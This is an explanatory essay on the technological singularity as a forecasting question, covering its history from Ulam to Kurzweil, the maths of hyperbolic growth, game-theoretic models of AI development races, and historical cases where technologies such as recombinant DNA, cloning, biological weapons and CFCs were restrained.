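# The Technological Singularity as a Forecasting Question: How Fast, How Stoppable, and Who Is Affected

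## What the singularity is and what forecasters ask about it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology advances too fast for people to predict or direct. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. They expect machines to become better than people at designing machines, after which the speed of improvement will no longer depend on how fast people think. The name comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity at a point where it breaks down. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), this usually happens because the function's value goes to infinity. In the technological singularity, the function is the rate of progress.

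Much of the writing about the singularity is philosophy or science fiction, but one can also try to forecast it, and people have been predicting dates for it for about sixty years.

### From a remark to a date

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a mathematician who had turned to the theory of computing late in life, about the accelerating progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's account of the conversation gives no date for this singularity and does not mention thinking machines. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were right, but that he had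 thought another calamity extremely likely soon after the war, which did not happen.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1964) introduced machines into the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also expected the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines to be short. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, he thought, doubling the money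 would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess about the design has proved more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement.

Later writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for Good's mechanism, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors. It is "full" when the systems need no human help. It can also be partial, to varying degrees, in which case the work that people still do can slow the whole process. Even full recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, because the gains can shrink if each generation of machines is much harder to improve than the last. Economic models can be used to study the conditions under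 which the gains grow instead.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its name. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his own work, gives a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first use of the name in print. Most people cite his later talk at a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), in which he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He saw four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also held that no government could prevent the outcome.

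Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years. As of October 2026, the window has a little over four years left. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but it was uncertain how much computing power would match the human brain. At a 1992 workshop he described, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, most thought parity was ten to forty years away, and a few suspected a gap of up to ten orders of magnitude.

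The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term "singularity," which he describes as a future period of technological change so fast that it irreversibly alters human existence. He predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a valid Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and cannot tell it from a person. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes his prediction that in 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. He repeated both dates in an interview for Science Friday, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), but added that the first milestone would probably come early.

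The second date rests on a calculation in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. A research group reconstructed it in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*:

1. In the early 2030s a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world spends about 10¹² dollars a year on computing by then, so one year's production comes to at least 10²⁶ computations per second. Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together is also 10²⁶.
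3. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars alone buys 10²⁶, and a year's production is a billion times the human total.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the third step. AI Impacts reasonably asked why, since his calculation doesn't explain why matching all human brains every year would not transform society but exceeding them a billion times would. The group also noted that Kurzweil expects the software to be ready in time but never compares its progress, in years, with that of the hardware.

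The inputs are also uncertain. An estimate of 10²⁶ for everyone alive implies roughly 10¹⁶ per person. In the Science Friday interview, as transcribed, Kurzweil put the requirement for human-level performance at about a trillion, or 10¹², which is ten thousand times less. His graph of computing per dollar rises from 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 to 135 billion at its latest point, which is about 54 doublings, or one every year and a half. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase takes about twenty years. It may be reassuring that such a large error in the input moves the date by only two decades, but that is longer than the gap between 2029 and 2045.

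### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s the word "singularity" covered several claims. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and gave each a mild and a strong form.

Accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associated with Kurzweil, is the claim that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong form, progress follows smooth curves that can be used to predict when new technologies will arrive. The event horizon is Vinge's claim, and by Yudkowsky's account the original meaning of "singularity", that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything people know. In the strong form, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind would require being as smart as it is. The intelligence explosion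 is Good's loop. In the strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces minds vastly beyond the human before it reaches physical limits.

The mild forms of these claims support one another, but the strong forms contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting something that would be unpredictable under the strong event horizon claim. They are also assuming that progress keeps its human pace, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

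Each claim can also be true while the others are false. Suppose that human engineers go on making computers cheaper at a constant rate for another fifty years, and that no machine ever takes over their work. Change accelerates, but there is no explosion and the trend stays easy to predict. Vinge would not have called that a singularity; without superhuman minds, he expected only a glut of technology that society never properly absorbed. Or suppose that biologists produce a few people of superhuman intellect who cannot improve themselves further. Their decisions might baffle everyone else while technology advanced at its old speed. An explosion could also happen without any earlier acceleration, if decades of slow progress ended in one machine able to redesign itself. The future could still be predictable after that if the explosion soon reached a limit that outsiders could estimate.

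Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for another. For example, a smooth graph of falling computing prices supports the claim of accelerating change but provides no evidence about whether AI systems can do AI research.

### What the infinity in the mathematics means

Growth is exponential when the doubling time is constant. A quantity that doubles every 12 months is 32 times larger after five years and 1,024 times larger after ten. It grows by the same factor every year and is still finite at every finite date. Kurzweil's graph shows exponential growth as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so 2045 is a threshold he chose, not a date when the curve becomes infinite. He acknowledges this in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he calls the term "singularity" a metaphor and writes that exponential growth "does not imply infinity".

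Growth is hyperbolic when the doubling time keeps shrinking in such a way that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Say that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The doublings then take 12, 9.6, 7.68 and 6.14 months, and so on. The sum of this endless series is finite:

12 + 12 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.8² + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

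Infinitely many doublings fit into five years. The two kinds of growth start out alike and then part company:

| Size compared with the start | Months needed, constant doubling time | Months needed, each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 |
| 32 times | 60 | 40.3 |
| 1,024 times | 120 | 53.6 |
| about 1 million times | 240 | 59.3 |
| about 1 billion times | 360 | 59.9 |

At the end of each doubling in the last column, the size equals (60 / (60 − t)) raised to the power 3.1, where t is the number of months elapsed. When t reaches 60, the formula divides by zero, which is a mathematical singularity.

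No real process can follow that curve to the end. After the billionfold mark, the next doubling would take about eleven hours, and the one after that less than nine. Machines run on finite energy and matter, signals take time to travel, and somebody or something has to build factories and wait for the results of experiments. At some point before month 60, the rule that shortened each doubling must stop holding.

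The infinity is still informative because it gives the latest date by which the model must fail. If the doubling time really is shrinking by a fifth each time, the process must hit a limit or start following a different rule within five years. The table also shows that a limit at a thousand times the starting level comes into play at month 53.6, and one at a billion times at month 59.9. The level of the limit therefore hardly affects when the climax comes but almost entirely determines its size, so an observer can use such a curve to estimate the timing but not the size.

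The date, however, is very sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, instead of 20 percent, the total is 120 months; at 5 percent it is 240. After two doublings, the only visible difference is that the second took 9.6 months in the 20 percent case and 10.8 in the 10 percent case, so a measurement error of five weeks would shift the predicted end by five years.

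### Questions that have answers

"Will there be a singularity?" is a poor question for a forecaster, because people who agree about every future event could still disagree about whether to call those events a singularity. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, but nobody can check that claim without a rule, agreed beforehand, for what counts as a singularity.

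The subject becomes easier to handle as four questions:

- Can anyone stop or substantially slow the progress that would lead there?
- When will AI systems reach particular capabilities, such as doing AI research without human help?
- Once they do, how fast does further change go?
- Who gains and who loses, both on the way there and afterwards?

The answers can vary independently. Progress might be unstoppable but slow, or fast but leave most people no better off. The third question calls for a conditional forecast, a forecast of one thing assuming another happens. Someone who thinks research is unlikely to be fully automated can still give one.

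A testable forecast needs a date, a probability, and a resolution rule, which describes the event exactly enough that people who disagree beforehand will agree afterwards whether it happened. For example, a forecaster might give a 30 percent probability that, by the end of 2030, an outside auditor will confirm that an AI system designed and trained its successor with no human contribution. Forecasters commonly score such predictions by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This forecast would score 0.49 if the auditor confirmed the event by the deadline and 0.09 otherwise. A lower total over many forecasts is better.

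By this standard Good did fairly well in 1964. He defined his machine, named a century and put the chance above one half. His being wrong tells us little about his judgement, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on 45 percent of the predictions they give a 55 percent chance. Vinge gave a clear window but no probability, saying only that he would be surprised if the event fell outside it. Kurzweil backed his 2029 date with a bet on the Turing test, which required both sides to agree on rules, but his 2045 date has no comparable rules.

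Loose criteria can also make two forecasts look further apart than they are. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, Kurzweil says AI reaches human level only when it matches the best human experts in every field, while the earlier dates of Elon Musk and others might hold only if the standard is an average person. The two camps could therefore expect the same machines in the same years. Forecasts that leave room for interpretation are hard to score, because the result depends heavily on who judges them. Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, but *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions independent estimates that are much lower.

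Even if a singularity is by definition the point beyond which prediction fails, forecasters can still make predictions about the approach to it. Vinge, who wrote that our models must be discarded at that point, made predictions about the approach that can be checked against events. He expected automation to move into higher and higher levels of work and new ideas to spread ever faster. He also wrote that if the singularity were not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep the trend going.

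Some things would remain predictable even beyond the singularity, so the strong claim of unpredictability goes too far. A spectator who could not guess a single move by Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could still have predicted that it would beat him. Physical limits on energy and signal speed would also constrain a superhuman engineer. Forecasts would lose detail gradually. A forecaster could reasonably put a range on the first doubling after AI systems take over AI research, but by the tenth, an honest range would exclude almost nothing.

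## Why technological progress may be hard to halt

Vinge argued that competition would make the singularity impossible for governments to prevent. Even if all of them understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue. In his view, each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

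The economics writer Noah Smith quoted this passage with approval in November 2026 on his blog, Noahpinion. He wrote that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it is going to happen. Smith is a little more optimistic than Vinge, because he thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but not halt it.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each advance in AI gives whoever uses it a competitive gain.
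2. No single actor can stop the others from making the advance.
3. An actor who abstains while the others go on loses ground to them.
4. Therefore everyone goes on, and progress continues even if all of them fear the result.

The premises are empirical claims about how much AI systems earn for their users, how many organisations can build them, and what happens to those that hold back. These premises alone do not establish that progress is hard to halt, because an actor who fears disaster might prefer losing ground to a rival. The conclusion follows only if the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger.

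### Whether each advance helps its owner

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, challenged premise 1 in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She pointed out that there are many machines nobody builds because they are worthless, and no treaty is needed to prevent them. An AI system that would probably kill its owners is worth less than nothing to them. They might still build it by mistake, but they would have no economic incentive to do so.

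This objection applies well to a single machine that everyone knows to be deadly, but less well to a long series of small improvements. Each new model may earn money and do little harm, and its builders may not know which model will be the first dangerous one. Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it clearly less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He would be wrong if such machines could be made safe with little loss of performance.

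Grace also doubts that economic incentives are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. A huge benefit therefore does not guarantee quick development. The example is weaker evidence about AI, however, because several well-funded companies are already pursuing AI's benefits.

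### Whether anyone can stop the others

How far premise 2 holds depends on how many actors there are and what they need. Training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. A government with influence over either company can make it much harder for a rival to compete. Grace lists restrictions on chip production and trade among the ways to slow AI down. She also guesses that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence for this.

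Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, thinks that an agreement among all the big developers not to build dangerous AI would only postpone the problem. Graphics processors, the chips used for AI, are everywhere, and published algorithms keep improving, so he thinks weaker developers would eventually catch up unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. He expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

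The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a more general version of this idea the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide (Bostrom, 2009, *The Future of Humanity*). On this view, funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected capability will still come, either by an indirect route or because general progress eventually makes the direct route easy enough to need only a tiny effort.

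The conjecture doesn't depend on competition, so it could hold even in a world without rival states or companies. Bostrom gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or people might never develop the one technology that would provide it. He also notes that people could obtain a capability without using it.

The conjecture's main weakness for forecasting is that it gives no date. Even if people avoided a technology for two hundred years, that would not be evidence against the conjecture, because they might still develop it later. So one can accept the conjecture and still think that a few governments could delay a particular kind of AI for decades. Premise 2 is too strong as a claim about the next few years, but it becomes more plausible the longer a halt has to last.

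### When it pays to hold back

Premise 3 says that abstaining has a cost, but the cost has to be compared with the cost of going on. Grace does this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, and if both build, neither takes anything. In one version of the game, building is safe. In another, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster if anyone builds, and a disaster costs each player 10 units instead. The expected payoffs for the first player are:

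| What the players do | Building is safe | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first player builds | +9 | −1 |
| Only the second player builds | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 |

When building is safe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which is the situation Vinge describes. Each player does better by building, no matter what the other does. Building yields 9 instead of 0 if the other refrains, and −1 instead of −10 if the other builds. Both therefore build and get −1, although both would get 0 if neither built.

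With a 50 percent chance of disaster, each player does best by doing what the other does. Building alone yields −1, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint, but refraining while the other builds is worse than building too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The outcome is stable if both players build or if neither does.

If p is the chance of disaster, a player who builds alone gets 9 − 20p, and a player who builds when the other also builds gets −1 − 10p. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 45 percent and an assurance game when p is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, a player does better by not building, whatever the other player does.

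Grace made these numbers up, and she notes that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. Raising the loss from a disaster from 10 units to 100 sharply lowers the risk at which the assurance game begins, to about 8 percent, while the upper limit stays at 90 percent. According to Grace, the median machine-learning researcher in surveys at the time put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. People who accept that estimate could therefore be in either game, depending on how they value the prize and the loss.

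In an assurance game, the outcome depends on how much each player trusts the other to refrain. In the 50 percent version, suppose one player thinks the other will refrain with probability q. Refraining then yields −10(1 − q) on average, and building yields −q − 6(1 − q), so refraining is better if q is above 80 percent. If the risk rises to 60 percent, q only needs to be above 50 percent. Evidence of danger that both players believe therefore makes building less attractive and reduces the amount of trust needed for restraint.

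Claims that AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling when each developer would rather refrain if the other does. If a developer is 85 percent sure that the other will refrain, and an expert then persuades them that the race is unstoppable, they will build, and the expert will seem to have been right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the expert's opinion makes no difference, because both developers would have built anyway. People who say that nobody can stop AI should therefore specify which game they think the developers are playing.

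Verification can help even when trust is low. Suppose each player promises to refrain unless they catch the other building, and a player who catches the other can join in quickly enough to tie. When building is safe, this removes the incentive to cheat only if the chance of getting caught is above 90 percent. When building carries a 20 percent chance of disaster, the game would ordinarily be a prisoner's dilemma, but a 63 percent chance of getting caught is enough. An agreement can therefore work with imperfect inspection, as long as the players can respond in time.

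Developers would also have to agree on what to measure. *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter by Zvi, reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models improved during pretraining and proposed using this as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and pretraining is the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. A common measure would make an agreement easier to write, but someone would still have to check that the published numbers are true and that no company is training an unreported model.

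Grace thinks the game is usually more complex than either version. For example, people often say that the United States would restrict AI if China were not certain to go ahead. If so, China is well placed to reduce the risk, because the United States would accept a mutual slowdown if China proposed one. She also points out that much coordination happens without treaties. People can refrain from harmful activities at the same time because they share information about the harm, fear stigma, or live under similar local laws.

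### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

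A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e measures the teams' enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win that it takes from a rival is worth s × e. However, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

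s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the winner less careful. A higher µ makes the winner more careful, because skill then matters more and cutting corners gains less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

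| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a moderate level of safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at the gap to the second team divided by e, so if the gap is small, it drops most of its precautions to stay ahead. But with low µ and low enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take few precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

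Every team in this model builds, so the model can't be used to judge whether a halt is possible. It does show that a race can become very dangerous even if nobody wants a disaster. It also suggests that merging teams or building trust between them could make a race safer. According to the paper, friendlier teams might also agree to be more careful than the equilibrium requires. Inspection is a more doubtful remedy, because inspectors checking for violations of a pause might also reveal how close each team was to finishing, which could make the race worse if the pause broke down.

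Safety research can also spread to rivals, so an actor can lose the race and still gain from having held back. This weakens premise 3. In one of Grace's models, unaligned AI (AI without acceptable goals) has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your opponent spends everything on capabilities, and half of your safety work also helps them. Putting all of your effort into safety reduces your chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero, but it is still the best choice, because it is better for a half-safe opponent to win than for either side to win with unsafe AI. Grace admits that the model is flawed in many ways, and the result depends on the numbers, especially on whether the opponent uses the research.

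### Deciding in time

Even people who can stop a technology may not know early enough that they should. David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can control a technology early on, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, businesses and jobs have grown up around the technology, and the people who depend on them resist change.

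*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes many environmental and safety risks that industrial countries have brought under control, so the dilemma is wrong if taken literally to mean that all control is impossible. Control was easier when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, when engineers could build precautions into a small number of facilities, or when the risk came from the research itself. It was harder when the cause of harm was new, when the risk depended on how people responded to the technology, or when the technology was diffuse and loosely defined.

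AI is mostly hard to restrict. A general-purpose system can cause harm in ways that nobody has seen before, and much depends on how people use it. Training the largest models would be easier to supervise than the millions of people who use the finished models, because it takes place in a limited number of big data centres.

Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedies. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and to prefer many small units to a few very large ones. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter with a similar idea, asking the government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend preparing now with policies that would do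 little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Preparing early avoids part of the dilemma, because a government can acquire the means of control while that is still easy and decide later whether to use them.

AI progress would be harder to halt if it accelerated. Whether it will is uncertain. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. If capability did follow the earlier hyperbolic curve, each doubling would take 20 percent less time than the last. During the year it takes to pass a law, systems would become 2.4 times as capable if the debate started in month 12, and 8.6 times as capable if it started in month 36. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) connects this tendency of technology to change faster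 than the law with Collingridge's dilemma.

A lead also becomes more valuable. With a constant doubling time of 12 months, a developer who is three months ahead always has systems 1.19 times as capable as its rival's. On the accelerating curve, the same lead makes them 1.21 times as capable in month 12, 2 times in month 48 and 8.6 times in month 57. A developer who pauses for three months near the end therefore gives up much more than one who pauses near the beginning. The assumption that a player who discovers the other cheating can still catch up also becomes less realistic.

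A more valuable lead makes building alone more attractive. In the game with a 50 percent chance of disaster, doubling the prize from 10 to 20 raises the payoff for building alone from −1 to +4. This turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building even if it trusts the other not to.

But fear may grow too. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in late 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If acceleration convinces developers that the danger is high, it could push them towards restraint even as the larger prize pushes them towards racing. We can't tell from the game which effect is stronger, because that depends on how quickly developers' beliefs change compared with the prize.

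### What a slower pace would buy

Smith thinks a slowdown is possible but not worth much. He writes that if an intelligence explosion would otherwise come in 2032, halving the pace of progress would delay it until 2037. This is right if the slowdown begins around the start of 2027 and continues until the explosion, because the remaining five years of progress would then take ten.

But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the pace halves. At a quarter of the normal pace, the five years of progress would take twenty, and the date would move to 2047. If the pace did not halve until 2030, only two years of progress would be left, and the explosion would come in 2034. The delay is proportional to the progress that remains, so a slowdown that starts only after there is clear evidence of danger would delay the explosion less than one that starts early.

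Smith describes five years as enough to spend time with loved ones and try some new restaurants. He assumes that once the explosion began, research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would immediately fall behind, and the superintelligent AI would decide its own alignment. He may be right, but the added years come before the explosion, when people are still designing the systems that will start it. Vinge thought the singularity unavoidable, but he also wrote that people are free to set its initial conditions, since even the largest avalanche starts with something small. If those conditions affect what happens afterwards, five more years to work on them could be very valuable.

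In August 2026, when he introduced Fist and Khan's essay on his blog, Smith was more favourable to a slowdown. He wrote that it might buy time for other precautions, such as better security around biological laboratories. Better laboratory security is useful even if an intelligence explosion never happens, because AI systems could still help someone design a dangerous virus.

Grace points out that safety research and policy work would continue during any delay, and that political relations and public opinion can change a lot in a few years. A one-year delay adds eight billion person-years, of which only a tiny part has to go into useful work. A short delay might also lead to a longer one if new evidence changed people's minds. She thinks many people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

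Grace takes seriously the possibility that slowing down later is better. Safety researchers may learn more from advanced systems than from today's, so a developer with a limited lead might do best to save it for the last stage. On Smith's dates, halving the pace in 2027 adds five years and halving it in 2030 adds two, so waiting is better only if a year of safety research near the end achieves more than two and a half years spread over the whole period.

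## Cases in which technologies were slowed or stopped

People have left a few useful technologies alone for decades despite being able to build them. These cases count against Vinge's argument, which implies that people will build any technology that gives its users an advantage, however much they fear it. But some agreements to restrain technologies failed, and one signatory to a treaty broke it on an enormous scale.

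### Experiments that biologists gave up

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or new resistance to antibiotics, might escape and infect people. Nobody inspected laboratories, but no serious breach came to light. Only a few groups could do the work, and they relied on the same journals and funders, so anyone who ignored the request would have found it hard to publish the results.

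The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, scientists replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen. The delay did not set the field back much, and by 1978 the company Genentech and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria. Experts can evidently stop quickly when they share a worry. But Paul Berg and the other scientists who called for the moratorium always meant to resume the experiments, so the case is little evidence about a halt that has to last.

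Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Many countries then banned human reproductive cloning, but there is no binding worldwide treaty and the United States has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned child in almost thirty years. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a clinic with a similar success rate would need a great many egg donors and surrogate mothers. Few people want a clone anyway, so people have lost almost nothing by giving up cloning.

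Editing the genes of embryos is a better test of whether a technology can be stopped, because many parents would pay to spare their children a disease. At an international summit in December 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this, but the checks were weak. The court that tried him found that his team had forged an ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not made them public. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later added the offence to its criminal law.

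The norm therefore failed to prevent the first breach, but no other laboratory has announced an edited child since. This may change, because American start-ups have been openly raising money for research on embryo editing since 2025.

### Weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and, because they were cheap, would mostly help poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it has no system of inspections.

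The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other governments could not prove them wrong. A defector provided detailed evidence in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. A large violation can evidently stay hidden for well over a decade when the work resembles ordinary research and takes place in closed buildings. Negotiators later spent six years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger commercial and military secrets without catching cheats.

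The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme, even though it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. On a strict racing argument, it would have restarted, but its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, so it did not need to match the Soviet programme.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an attempt to control a weapon that everyone thought useful. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activities, inspect every country, and punish violators without any state having a veto. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Both sides had reason to be afraid, since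 the American plan required the Soviet Union to stop while its rival still had the weapon, and the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm without knowing whether its rival had stopped.

Limits on nuclear tests were more successful because tests are easier to detect than research. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it must have prepared in the meantime. In 1963 the three countries agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, so the arms race continued through underground testing. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions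 has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, North Korea was the only country confirmed to have conducted a nuclear test between the middle of 1998 and the end of 2024.

### Airliners and refrigerants

The US Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971, and two years later the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flights over American land because of the noise. The ban was easy to enforce because everybody under the flight path would have heard a violation. It stood for 52 years, until President Trump ordered the regulator to lift it in June 2025. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, consistent with the racing argument, but airlines flew only fourteen, and the last retired in 2003. The Soviet equivalent carried passengers for less than a year. The United States therefore lost very little by holding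 back. It is hard to say how much of this was restraint, because high fuel costs would have kept supersonic travel rare even without a ban.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable chemicals widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so staying out brought little advantage, and a common fund helped poorer countries with the cost. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, which made the phase-out far less expensive.

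Countries report their own production of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, but scientists also measure the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action, and emissions soon fell. The cheating did not lead other countries to abandon the agreement.

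### Conditions under which restraint has held

| Case | What holding back cost | How others could notice a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few months of research | Colleagues and publications | Ended after seven months, as planned |
| Human cloning | Very little | A child's DNA | No proven case since 1997 |
| Embryo editing | Possible treatments | Mostly by publicity | One known offender |
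| Biological weapons | Little, for a nuclear power | No dependable way | Massive secret breach |
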